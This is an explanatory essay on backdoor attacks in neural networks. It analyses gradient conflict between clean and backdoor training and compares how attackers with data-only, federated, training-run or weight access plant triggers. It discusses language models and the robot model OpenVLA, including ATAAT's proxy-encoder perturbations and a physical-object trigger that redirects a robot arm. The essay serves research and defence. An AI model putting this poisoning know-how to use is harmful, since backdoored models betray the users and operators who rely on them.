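# Gradient decoupling in neural network backdoor attacks, and how the attacker's access shapes the method

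## What is a backdoor, and how can learning it disturb the normal task?

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. On every other input, the model does its normal job, called the clean task. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first backdoor attack through training data to 2017. In that attack, called BadNets, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed the labels of those pictures to a single class. The classifier learned to assign any picture with the patch to that class. Language models can learn the same sort of rule, which Microsoft, in *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), likens to a conditional instruction to carry out the attacker's chosen action when a certain phrase appears.

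A model with a backdoor has to learn the normal task and the backdoor with the same set of weights, and learning one can interfere with the other. Gradient decoupling refers to methods that bring this interference close to zero. Some need only a few altered training examples, while others require control of the training run or of the finished model. If an attacker's access determined their method, defenders would know what to look for at each point of entry, so it is worth testing whether it does.

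A trigger can be a pattern of pixels, a phrase or an everyday object. NIST cites a face-recognition attack in which sunglasses and earrings served as triggers. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a trigger for image classifiers as a function that changes a picture by no more than some small distance and makes the model return the attacker's target label with probability close to 1. Sunglasses can meet the second condition, but they may change the picture too much to meet the first. To use any backdoor, the attacker must later be able to include its trigger in the model's input.

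The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, can be tiny. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites successful attacks at rates of 1% on recommender systems built on language models and 0.005% (one example in 20,000) elsewhere.

Researchers then judge the result by two numbers. The clean success rate is how often the model does the clean task correctly when no trigger is present. The attack success rate is how often the trigger works, which can be defined in two ways. Suppose a robot arm is told to pick up a bowl and the attacker wants it to pick up a cup. Targeted success counts only the trials in which the arm picks up the cup, while untargeted success counts every trial in which it fails to pick up the bowl. The untargeted rate can be high even without a backdoor, because a model that fails 90% of its tasks with no trigger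 will also fail about 90% with one.

### Gradients and training steps

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which in a large model are billions of adjustable numbers. Training starts from a loss, a single number that is high when the model's outputs are far from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each weight, and that entry is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases. Seen as an arrow in a space with one dimension per weight, the gradient points in the direction of steepest rise. A training step therefore moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

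$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\, g$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the step size. The training program repeats this update thousands of times, each time with a gradient averaged over a new batch of examples.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) write the attacker's objective as the clean loss plus $\lambda$ times the backdoor loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the backdoor. An attacker who runs the training can choose $\lambda$ freely. For an attacker who can only add examples to the dataset, and so can't set $\lambda$, the poisoning rate has much the same effect. If 5% of the examples are poisoned, the average gradient is 0.95 times the clean gradient plus 0.05 times the backdoor gradient.

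The gradient cosine compares the directions of the two arrows:

$$\cos(g_{\text{backdoor}}, g_{\text{clean}}) = \frac{g_{\text{backdoor}} \cdot g_{\text{clean}}}{\|g_{\text{backdoor}}\|\,\|g_{\text{clean}}\|}$$

The dot in the numerator means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and the double bars mean the length of a gradient. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting when their cosine is below zero.

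To see why the sign matters, take a step on clean examples alone. The weights move by $-\eta\, g_{\text{clean}}$. For a short move, the change in the backdoor loss is roughly its own gradient multiplied by the move:

$$\Delta L_{\text{backdoor}} \approx g_{\text{backdoor}} \cdot (-\eta\, g_{\text{clean}}) = -\eta\,(g_{\text{backdoor}} \cdot g_{\text{clean}})$$

If the product is positive, a clean training step also lowers the backdoor loss, so the model learns a little of the backdoor from clean data. If it is negative, the step raises the backdoor loss and undoes some of what the model learned from the poisoned examples, which is called gradient interference. If it is zero, the step does not change the backdoor loss, at least to this order of approximation. Similarly, a step on poisoned examples alone changes the clean loss by $-\eta\,(g_{\text{backdoor}} \cdot g_{\text{clean}})$.

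Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) derived this rule in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* to find out which training examples had influenced a given prediction. They tested it on a network of 240,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits, and the predicted and actual changes in loss at single steps had a correlation of 0.978. This is good support for the approximation, though on a very small model. The error grows with the square of the step size, and the formula is for plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimiser used to train most large models, rescales the gradient before each step, so the backdoor gradient must then be multiplied by the change Adam actually makes to the weights.

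### A worked example

Suppose a model has two weights and a step size of 0.1. The clean gradient is (1, 0) and the backdoor gradient is (−0.4, 0.92), so the cosine between them is about −0.4. With 95% clean and 5% poisoned data, the combined gradient is 0.95 × (1, 0) + 0.05 × (−0.4, 0.92) = (0.93, 0.046). Its dot product with the backdoor gradient is −0.372 + 0.042, or about −0.33. Multiplying this by −0.1 gives the change in backdoor loss, which is a rise of about 0.033 per step, so training on the poisoned data makes the backdoor worse. If the backdoor gradient were instead (0, 1), orthogonal to the clean one, the backdoor loss would fall by 0.005 per step, which is slow but is the direction the attacker wants.

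| Case | Clean gradient | Backdoor gradient | Cosine | Combined gradient | Change in clean loss | Change in backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | (1, 0) | (−0.4, 0.92) | −0.4 | (0.93, 0.046) | −0.093 | +0.033 |
| Orthogonal | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | (0.95, 0.05) | −0.095 | −0.005 |
| Conflict, short clean gradient | (0.1, 0) | (−0.4, 0.92) | −0.4 | (0.075, 0.046) | −0.0008 | −0.0012 |

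Nearly all the harm in the first row is to the backdoor. The clean loss still drops by 0.093 per step, compared with 0.095 in the orthogonal case. The clean loss would rise only if more than 71% of the data were poisoned or, with 5% poisoned, if the backdoor gradient were about 48 times as long as the clean one. Such a large ratio is more plausible when the model already does its clean task well, because its clean gradient is then short.

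The straight-line rule can also underestimate the damage. Yu and colleagues write that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own", since averaging them still lowers the total loss. They attribute the harm to cases where one gradient is much longer than the other and the loss surface also curves sharply upward along the step. The step then lowers the dominant task's loss less than the straight-line rule predicts and raises the other task's loss more.

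The rule's main limitation is that it describes only one point in training. At the point in the first row, the attacker would have to poison about 28% of the data for the backdoor loss to start falling. Yet attacks have worked with 1% and even 0.005% of the data poisoned. Either the gradients in those cases did not conflict like this, or the conflict did not last.

The interference might not last, because the clean loss flattens out and its gradient shrinks as the model gets better at the clean task. Garima and colleagues observed this late in their training runs. In the third row of the table, the clean gradient has kept its direction but is only a tenth as long as before. The cosine is still −0.4, but both losses now fall. Joint training comes to rest where 0.95 times the clean gradient plus 0.05 times the backdoor gradient equals zero. Unless both gradients are themselves zero, they then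 point in exactly opposite directions and the cosine is −1, however well the model does both tasks. So a negative cosine does not prove that no model can do both.

Cosines measured in real training runs call for two smaller cautions. First, the cosine depends on the examples used to compute each gradient. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) describes an experiment on chemical compounds in which the cosine became a worse guide to how two tasks were related as they shared fewer compounds. For a backdoor, this is a reason to compare the same scenes with and without the trigger. Second, the rule is about training loss, whereas an attacker cares about behaviour on new inputs. *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (2024) found that the effect of gradient conflict on training loss could not by itself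 explain how much tasks gained or lost from joint training.

### Four levels of access

How an attacker can handle a conflict depends on which parts of the process they can access. Many would have access to only some of the training data. *SCR* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned samples, describes the typical case, in which a malicious contributor alters some of the images they supply, and the labels where necessary, but has no control over the model or the training. An attacker can also post a poisoned dataset on GitHub or Hugging Face for victims to download and train on. Some attackers can't control the labels either. NIST gives the example of malware files, which anyone can submit to a threat-intelligence platform but which antivirus tools then label. Attacks without control of the labels, called "clean-label" attacks, usually need more poisoned examples.

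Attackers can also plant a backdoor through federated learning, in which several participants train one model together without pooling their data, as a group of hospitals might do with patient records. Each participant trains a local copy and sends the changes to a central server, which combines them. An attacker who is one of the participants has full control over their own data and training and can send the server any update, but they do not control the other participants or how the server combines the updates.

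An attacker can gain control of the whole training process through ordinary outsourcing. Abad and colleagues describe a victim who has a clean dataset and has chosen a model design but lacks the computing power to train it, and so pays a third party to do the training. That third party can change the data, the loss function, the order in which the model learns things and the code itself, though in the paper's own attacks it only poisons the data and keeps the training procedure standard. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, also describes an attacker who trains their own model, plants a backdoor in it and releases it to the public.

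Finally, an attacker may have access only to the finished weights. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor by editing a model's stored weights, without retraining it. According to Microsoft, an attacker could gain this access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so a company's internal models are exposed as well as those it downloads. As of November 2026, Microsoft had not seen real attackers use the technique.

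Access at one level does not always include access at another. Someone who steals the password to the storage server can rewrite every weight but may never have seen a training example. One product can also be attacked at several levels. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses both poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) as ways to make coding agents run an attacker's code.

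In *ATAAT* (May 2026), Chen, Long and colleagues proposed choosing the decoupling strategy based on the attacker's access. An attacker who can only poison the training set would use specially designed data, while one who can change the weights would confine the backdoor to little-used neurons. The researchers tested this on OpenVLA, a robot model.

### The robot models behind much of the evidence

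OpenVLA is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) explains that a VLA model starts as a model already trained on images and text from the web, and is then trained further to output actions alongside or instead of words. RT-2, the first VLA model, wrote its actions as text tokens, the small units in which a language model reads and writes. A backdoor in a VLA model affects how a robot physically moves, and an object on a table can trigger it.

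*OpenVLA* (2024) presented a model with 7 billion weights, trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes, and its developers released the weights and the training code. The model appears often in backdoor research, partly because anyone can download it, adapt it and measure its gradients.

Most groups use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead of retraining all 7 billion weights. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small adapters alongside them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, or 16.8 million numbers, an adapter consists of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 32 and 32 by 4,096, whose product the model adds to the original. Together they have about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many. *SymVD* (2026), which adapted OpenVLA with matrices of this width, reports a total of 1.45% across the whole model. Because a training step can only change trainable weights, both tasks have to share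 the adapters in a LoRA run, and a cosine calculated on the adapters could differ from one calculated over the whole network.

The usual test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Its suites vary the layout, objects and goals, and one consists of long sequences of actions. Kadam and Parsa call it the most widely reported benchmark for VLA models, but they are blunt about its weaknesses. Scores now cluster near 100%, and an improved version of OpenVLA reaches 97.1%. In one follow-up test, OpenVLA's score fell from above 90% on the standard tasks to 0% when the testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. In another, changing the camera angle or the robot's starting pose cut success from about 95% to under 30% across the models tested.

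Those failures had nothing to do with backdoors, but they make the attack figures harder to interpret. A clean success rate on LIBERO measures performance only in familiar scenes. A trigger object on the table also changes the scene slightly, which might make even an unpoisoned model fail. An untargeted attack success rate on LIBERO is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor unless tests show that an unpoisoned copy of the model performs normally with the same object present.

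## Do backdoor and clean gradients really conflict?

Chen and colleagues blame conflicting gradients for the failure of earlier backdoor attacks on robot models. Their main evidence is a cosine of about −0.4 between the backdoor and clean gradients, measured for one attack on one model. In image classifiers, the measured cosines are positive, so learning the clean task should slightly help the model learn the backdoor. The two kinds of model differ in several ways, and neither set of experiments isolates why the signs differ.

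### Angles in image classifiers

In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) studied 14 published attacks. They took their main measurements on ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights, using CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They trained the network on clean and poisoned pictures together and compared its state after 10 and 100 passes through the data (epochs).

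The networks learned the backdoors before they finished learning the clean task. With BadNets, the trigger worked on every test picture by epoch 10, when the network classified only 71% of clean pictures correctly. Clean accuracy then rose to 94% by epoch 100, matching a network trained without poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues give these figures for 13 of the attacks, all of which had a success rate of at least 93% by epoch 10.

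To measure interference, they took 1,024 random clean and poisoned images, computed the average gradient for each kind over the whole network, and converted the cosine between the two averages into an angle. At 90° the gradients are orthogonal, and at larger angles they conflict. The table shows some of their results on the same scale as those from the robot model.

| Model and attack | Weights included | Angle | Cosine |
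|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, BadNets, epoch 10 | All | 72.37° | 0.30 |
| Image classifier, BadNets, epoch 100 | All | 78.79° | 0.19 |
| Image classifier, WaNet (slightly warped pictures), epoch 100 | All | 65.44° | 0.42 |
| Image classifier, Composite (a mix of ordinary features), epoch 100 | All | 42.95° | 0.73 |
| Image classifier, no backdoor, epoch 100 | All | 42.27° | 0.74 |
| Robot model, baseline attack | Adapters only | about 114° | about −0.4 |
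| Robot model, ATAAT | Adapters only | about 90° | near 0 |

The angle between the backdoor and clean gradients was below 90° for all 13 attacks at both points in training. The poisoning rate made little difference. For a patch trigger, the angle was about 78° with 1% of the data poisoned and 80° with 50%. The design of the attack mattered more. When the trigger worked only on pictures from one class, the angle fell to around 50°. The Composite attack had a cosine of 0.73 and still succeeded 94% of the time, so a backdoor doesn't need orthogonal gradients to work.

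### Is 70° orthogonal?

Zhang and colleagues describe most of these gradients as tending towards orthogonality, because they say an angle of about 70° generally counts as orthogonal in deep networks. They cite *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2021) for this convention, but that paper compares its angles with 90° and doesn't set a threshold at 70°.

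The cosine of 70° is 0.34, so to first order, a clean training step at that angle lowers the backdoor loss 34% as much as an equally long step in the direction that lowers it fastest. Chance can't explain a cosine this large, because two random directions in a space of 11 million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0003, which puts the angle within a few hundredths of a degree of 90°.

Random directions are a harsh standard, though, because gradients in the same network have a lot in common. For example, once a network classifies both kinds of picture correctly, it can lower both losses by becoming more confident. A fairer comparison is the 42° angle in the network without a backdoor, which presumably comes from two batches of ordinary pictures. The 79° angle is clearly larger.

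The rise from 72° to 79° is weaker evidence that training separates the two tasks, because the angle rose more over the same period in the network without a backdoor, from 31° to 42°. Noise is one likely cause. A gradient averaged over a limited number of pictures is only an estimate of the true gradient. As the true gradient shrinks, the estimate's random error matters more and pushes measured angles towards 90°.

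Even by the 70° convention, only BadNets passed at epoch 10. At epoch 100, seven of the 13 attacks passed, and an eighth missed by 0.04°.

### The theorem on later clean training

Zhang and colleagues also prove that later clean training leaves an orthogonal backdoor unchanged. Let $\theta_b$ be the weights once the model has learned the backdoor, $\theta_c$ the weights after it has then learned the clean task, and $f(x_b, \theta)$ the model's output on a poisoned example. If the output changes in a straight line as the weights change, then

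$$f(x_b, \theta_c) = f(x_b, \theta_b) + \nabla_\theta f(x_b, \theta_b) \cdot (\theta_c - \theta_b)$$

The last term is the gradient of the output multiplied by the total change in the weights. If the two are orthogonal, the term is zero and the output stays the same.

The proof is short because its assumptions are strong. It treats the backdoor and the clean task as two separate phases of training, although most attacks mix the data. To check this, Zhang and colleagues trained a network for 10 epochs on poisoned data and then for 100 on clean data alone. The trigger still worked every time, which agrees with the theorem. But the final angle was 72.55°, where the first-order rule predicts that clean training would strengthen the backdoor. Because the attack success rate was already 100%, the experiment can't show whether clean training strengthens the backdoor or leaves it unchanged.

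The theorem also requires every poisoned example's output gradient to be orthogonal to the whole change in the weights, but the measured angles are between two average loss gradients at a single point in training. If clean training lowers the loss on half of the poisoned examples and raises it on the other half, the average gradients may be orthogonal even though the output changes on every example.

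The straight-line assumption is the hardest to defend. In theory, it holds for extremely wide networks, whose weights barely move during training. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) tested this by training wider and wider networks on a sequence of tasks. It found that the weights still moved substantially at widths beyond those used in practice, and concluded that practical networks are too narrow for this wide-network effect to reduce forgetting.

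Mirzadeh and colleagues are more positive about width. When they widened a small network from 32 to 2,048 units per layer, the gradients of successive tasks moved closer to 90°, and the average loss of accuracy on earlier tasks fell from 37 to 27 percentage points. But that is still far from the theorem's prediction of no change.

For gradients that are not orthogonal, Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the backdoor's error after clean training. The bound is twice the error before clean training, plus a term that grows with the square of the overlap between the clean and poisoned examples' gradients. Their derivation inverts a matrix that is invertible only if there are at least as many clean examples as weights, but the paper assumes a network with more weights than examples. This flaw looks repairable, because the same bound follows from the standard solution for such a network,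 which is the smallest weight change that fits the clean data. The bound would still depend on the straight-line assumption.

### The negative cosine in a robot model

Chen and colleagues tracked the cosine between the backdoor and clean gradients while fine-tuning OpenVLA with LoRA, using only the adapter weights in the calculation. Their baseline adapted BadVLA, an attack designed for someone who controls the training process, to attackers with less access. With this baseline, the cosine dropped early in training and settled at around −0.4 after 400 steps, fluctuating between −0.2 and −0.5. With their own method, ATAAT, it stayed near zero or slightly above it.

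They argue that the conflict arises because the model has to produce very different actions for two almost identical camera images. The gradients therefore point in opposing directions, and the clean gradient, which dominates, suppresses the backdoor. They also blame the conflict for a collapse in normal performance. The model poisoned with the adapted BadVLA finished training with a loss of 1.42, compared with 0.12 for an unpoisoned model, and succeeded at 17.5% of its clean tasks instead of 91.5%.

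A cosine of −0.4 doesn't explain that collapse by itself. In this experiment 5% of the data was poisoned, so a conflict of that size should mostly harm the backdoor unless the backdoor gradient is far longer than the clean one. Chen and colleagues don't report gradient lengths.

Another of their experiments fits this expectation better. ATAAT combines a visible trigger with a faint perturbation of the image that is meant to keep the gradients apart. When they left out the perturbation, the attack success rate fell to 3.2%, but the model still succeeded at 88.1% of its clean tasks. The model poisoned with their BadNets baseline, which also relies on a visible patch, succeeded at only 4.5%. The two runs used different LIBERO suites, but task difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap, because the run that scored 88.1% used the suite with long action sequences. Something about the baselines other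 than a visible trigger probably caused their clean performance to collapse.

The failure to fit the data may even cause the gradient conflict, rather than result from it. Suppose training fails for an unrelated reason, such as poor settings for the baseline. The model then has large errors on both tasks, and since joint training settles where the two gradients oppose each other, the −0.4 would result from the failed training.

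It is also unclear how much of ATAAT's success comes from removing the conflict. The perturbation also makes the poisoned image resemble the attacker's target in the features of a public model, which could make the backdoor easier to learn regardless of the angle between the gradients. Chen and colleagues didn't test the two effects separately.

### How the same data can help or conflict

A model with two weights can produce both signs. Its output is the first weight times the first input number plus the second weight times the second. The clean input is (1, 0) and its correct output is 0. The trigger changes the second number from 0 to $\rho$, and the attacker wants an output of 1. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each example is its error multiplied by its input.

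| Weights | Trigger size $\rho$ | Clean gradient | Backdoor gradient | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, −0.25) | −0.89 |
| (0.5, 0) | 2 | (0.5, 0) | (−0.5, −1) | −0.45 |
| (−1, 0) | 0.5 | (−1, 0) | (−2, −1) | +0.89 |

In the first two rows, the model outputs 0.5 for both inputs, which is too high for one and too low for the other, so the gradients conflict. In the last row, both outputs are too low, so the gradients agree. Whether the gradients conflict therefore depends on the stage of training as well as the data. With weights (0, 1/$\rho$), the model does both tasks perfectly, so the conflict isn't permanent.

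A larger trigger brings the cosine closer to zero because it lengthens the backdoor gradient. A step on the poisoned example lowers the backdoor loss four times as fast with the larger trigger. The dot product of the two gradients is −0.25 in both of the first two rows, so a clean step still raises the backdoor loss by the same amount. A cosine near zero can therefore mean that the backdoor is easier to learn, even though the clean task interferes just as much.

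In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) analyse the extreme case in which the poison does not overlap with the clean data, for example because it uses a pixel that is zero in every clean picture. For linear models like the one above, they prove that the best model trained with the poison gives exactly the same outputs on clean inputs as the best model trained without it. A single poisoned example can be enough to plant the backdoor. If the clean data overlap with the poison, their proof requires a stronger poison, and the required strength grows with both the overlap and the number of clean examples.

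The proof that one example is enough extends to ReLU networks, a common type whose hidden units each output zero or a positive number. The proof then requires very wide layers, random starting weights that training changes only a limited amount, and a squared-error loss. The attacker must also know some facts about the training, including the number of examples and a bound on their size, but not the examples themselves.

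The guarantee of identical clean behaviour applies only to linear models. For other models, Peinemann and colleagues show that the error on clean data is at most 1/(1 − 1/*n*) times the error on the poisoned mixture, where *n* is the number of training examples. With 50,000 examples, that factor is 1.00002. The bound is weak evidence about interference, because clean data make up nearly all of the mixture and the bound doesn't show that the error on the mixture is low.

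The proofs also use poison that lies purely in the attacker's chosen direction, whereas most real attacks add a trigger to an ordinary picture, so the poisoned picture overlaps with the clean data. The authors leave open whether a filter would detect poison as unusual as theirs.

In an older paper, *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) approached the same question by comparing the tasks themselves. They defined a distance between the clean task and the backdoor task, based on how often each input-output pair occurs in each. The distance is 0 for identical tasks and 1 for completely different ones. To estimate it, they assumed that fully trained models closely reproduce the true probabilities, and that inputs with the trigger are more common in the backdoor task than in normal data.

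On CIFAR-10, BadNets scored between 0.95 and 0.98 on a normalised version of this scale. An attack called WB, which makes the network's internal features for triggered pictures resemble those for clean ones, scored between 0.18 and 0.67. WB was also harder for the network to learn, working 8% of the time at the lowest poisoning level, compared with 39% for BadNets. The two-weight model would suggest this, since overlapping features leave less for the backdoor to use.

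However, similar tasks aren't always hard to learn together. Tang and colleagues designed an attack that scored between 0.25 and 0.37 and still worked 79% of the time at the lowest poisoning level, though it required control of the training process. Their distance describes the data rather than the gradients, so we can't tell from a small distance whether the gradients conflict.

### Why the robot model might differ

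The similarity of the inputs, which is Chen and colleagues' explanation for the conflict, can't be enough to cause it. A BadNets picture differs from the original only by a small patch and also needs a different output, yet the cosine between the backdoor and clean gradients in the image classifier was positive. Perhaps a robot's continuous movements make the conflict worse than a choice between ten classes would, although the loss in Chen and colleagues' paper, the negative log-probability of the correct action, has the same form that image classifiers normally use. They didn't compare different kinds of output, so this explanation is untested.

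The experiments also differ in how much of the model can change. Zhang and colleagues measured gradients across an entire image network. In the robot experiments, the image encoder was frozen and only the adapters were trained. A frozen encoder can't learn to amplify a small trigger, so in the two-weight model, $\rho$ stays small and the possible conflict stays large.

Image classifiers provide some indirect evidence for this. In networks with four, six and eight convolutional layers, Zhang and colleagues measured final angles of 60°, 69° and 76°, so the gradients were closer to orthogonal in larger networks. However, the gradients were still partly aligned in all three networks, and none of the networks used adapters. Chen and colleagues tested only one adapter width and did not compare it with training the full model, so the effect on robot models is also untested.

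The robot model also had very few poisoned examples. Each LIBERO task had 29 to 50 recorded demonstrations, so a poisoning rate of 5% meant between one and three altered demonstrations per task. In CIFAR-10, even 1% is 500 pictures. Tang and colleagues showed that having few poisoned examples can weaken an image backdoor. BadNets worked nearly every time with 500 altered pictures but only 39% of the time with about 25. However, they were measuring attack success, and scarcity doesn't explain a steady cosine of −0.4 well, because a gradient averaged over fewer examples is noisier, and noise tends to push a cosine towards zero.

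The best-supported explanation is the design of the baseline attacks. The −0.4 cosine comes from an adapted version of BadVLA, which was designed for a different level of access. In Chen and colleagues' own run with only a visible trigger, the model kept nearly all of its clean performance. They didn't report the cosine for that run, and it would be useful to measure it next, ideally with the same tasks and adapters as the baseline. A clearly negative cosine would suggest that conflict is common in robot models but mainly harms the backdoor. A cosine near zero would suggest that the conflict came from the adapted BadVLA attack and that the visible trigger failed for some other reason.

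## What can an attacker do who controls only some training data?

An attacker who can only supply training examples can't see the victim's gradients or change how the training program combines them. To avoid gradient interference, they would have to design examples whose gradients don't conflict, which is called implicit decoupling. ATAAT, from Chen and colleagues, includes a method of this kind, and its trigger worked in 83.5% of trials on one set of robot tasks. However, other groups have planted targeted backdoors in the same robot model with ordinary poisoned data, so an attacker doesn't always need to separate the gradients.

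### How a poisoned image could keep the gradients apart

Each poisoned training image in ATAAT contains a visible trigger, such as an object on the table, and a perturbation meant to be too faint for people to notice. Chen and colleagues say that the visible trigger alone activates the backdoor after training.

To choose the perturbation, the attacker needs a substitute for the victim's model. ATAAT uses a proxy encoder, a public model that converts an image into a list of numbers called features. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes this sum as small as possible:

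$$-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\, e_{\text{target}}\big) + \mu\,\big|\cos(g_{\text{poison}},\, g_{\text{clean}})\big|$$

Here $x$ is the image with the visible trigger, $f$ is the proxy encoder, $e_{\text{target}}$ is a set of features representing the attacker's target, and $\mu$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term falls as the poisoned image's features become more like the target's. The second falls as the angle between the gradients of the poisoned and clean images, both computed on the proxy, approaches 90 degrees. The paper defines these gradients inconsistently, taking them at the proxy's feature layer in the main text but over the proxy's weights in the appendix.

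The absolute value in the second term penalises a positive cosine as much as a negative one. This is an odd choice for an attacker, who would benefit from a positive cosine like those in Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers.

The perturbation also has to work on a model the attacker has never seen. Chen and colleagues argue that encoders trained to match images with text organise their features in similar ways, so a perturbation that separates poisoned images from clean ones in one encoder should do so in another. In their experiments, the victim's image encoder stays frozen, so training can't undo the separation, and the adapters learn to respond to it.

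A single layer shows how this could reduce interference. The gradient for the layer's weights is the error at its output multiplied by the features at its input. The dot product of two such gradients is therefore the dot product of their errors times the dot product of their features. If the features are orthogonal, their dot product is zero, so the gradients are orthogonal too, regardless of the errors.

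Suppose a clean image has features (1, 0) and the same image with a visible trigger has features (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.8, so a training step on the triggered image changes the layer's output for the clean image 80% as much as for the triggered one. If a perturbation moves the triggered image's features to (0.1, 0.995), that figure falls to 10%. A training step on the perturbed image still changes the output for an image with only the visible trigger 68% as much as for the perturbed one, which could explain why the attacker doesn't need the perturbation after training. Chen and colleagues don't report how far their perturbations moved the features in OpenVLA.

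### Results on OpenVLA

Chen and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data and fine-tuned OpenVLA in the usual way. They compared ATAAT with three other attacks, tried four proxy encoders and removed each half of the trigger in turn. LIBERO's Spatial suite varies the layout of objects, and its Long suite (also called LIBERO-10) has long sequences of actions.

| Training data | Suite | Clean success | Targeted attack success |
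|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | Spatial | 91.5% | – |
| ATAAT, CLIP as proxy | Spatial | 88.8% | 83.5% |
| ATAAT, SigLIP as proxy | Spatial | 86.2% | 81.4% |
| ATAAT, ViT-B/16 as proxy | Spatial | 87.1% | 22.7% |
| ATAAT, ResNet-50 as proxy | Spatial | 89.0% | 14.2% |
| Adapted BadVLA | Spatial | 17.5% | 13.1% |
| Latent-Poisoning (an attack on features) | Spatial | 13.6% | 10.1% |
| BadNets baseline | Spatial | 4.5% | 0.8% |
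| ATAAT, CLIP as proxy | Long | 89.4% | 84.7% |
| ATAAT without the perturbation | Long | 88.1% | 3.2% |
| ATAAT without the visible trigger | Long | 89.9% | 0.5% |

The paper reports the BadNets result carelessly. Its text gives the clean success rate, 4.5%, as the attack success rate, and another of its tables lists the attack success rate as 0.0%. On any of these figures, BadNets is far below ATAAT.

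ATAAT did about as well on the suite that varies the objects, with 85.9% targeted success and 90.1% clean success. The backdoor still worked when the researchers reworded the instructions. Its success rate on Spatial fell only to 81.2% with synonyms and to 79.4% with restructured sentences. The researchers also show photographs of a real robot responding to a water bottle, a cup and a pointing hand, but give no success rates for it.

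The choice of proxy made a large difference. The two successful proxies, CLIP and SigLIP, learned from images paired with text, whereas ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 learned from standard vision tasks. Chen and colleagues conclude that this difference in training matters more than the network's architecture. Comparing CLIP with ViT-B/16 supports their conclusion, since both are vision transformers. But CLIP and SigLIP are also much larger, with roughly 300 and 400 million weights compared with 86 and 25 million, so size could be part of the reason.

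The SigLIP result is also weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because OpenVLA's image encoder is built partly from SigLIP, so an attacker who used it would already have a model closely related to part of the victim's. CLIP is a fairer test, and it did slightly better. This suggests that closeness to the victim's features isn't all that matters, although a difference of two percentage points could easily be chance.

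### Does interference explain the failures?

Chen and colleagues blame interference for the baseline's failure at both tasks, but interference doesn't easily explain the results with the proxies that failed. With ResNet-50 as the proxy, the trigger rarely worked, but the model still succeeded at 89.0% of its clean tasks, compared with 4.5% for the BadNets baseline.

Chen and colleagues don't report the gradient cosine for this run, so the backdoor could have failed for either of two reasons. The ResNet-50 perturbation may not have separated the gradients in OpenVLA. In that case they presumably conflicted, as they would with a plain trigger, yet the model still learned its clean tasks. Or the perturbation may have separated them, and the backdoor failed for another reason. Orthogonal gradients would then not be enough for a successful attack, and the resemblance to the target might be much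 of the reason when attacks do succeed.

The model trained without a perturbation also kept its clean performance, so the baseline's collapse may instead come from the movements in its poisoned examples. *BadVLA* (2025) reports an even worse collapse, in which pairing a visible trigger with random movements left OpenVLA with 0% clean success on all four LIBERO suites. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of random movements on SmolVLA, a robot model. It succeeded at 69% to 79% of its clean tasks when the poisoned demonstrations contained random movements, and at 90% to 92% when the movements followed one rule. The backdoor also worked more often when the movements followed the rule. Guo and colleagues suggest that random movements vary too much for the model to learn a pattern from them.

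This can only be part of the explanation. Random movements lowered SmolVLA's performance by 13 to 23 percentage points, far less than the drop in the BadNets baseline. Chen and colleagues don't say which movements that baseline used. Poor training settings could also have contributed to the collapse. But the collapse is so severe that the baseline is a bad guide to what ordinary data poisoning can do.

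### Targeted backdoors from ordinary poisoned data

Two papers from 2025 had already used data poisoning to put backdoors in robot models, although Chen and colleagues write that ATAAT is the first to do so. One of them, *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), presents GoBA, an attack in which the attacker adds demonstrations to the dataset and has no access to the model. The trigger is a box with a toxic-material label. When the box is in view, the attack is meant to make the robot ignore its instructions, pick up the box and put it down on the right side of the work surface.

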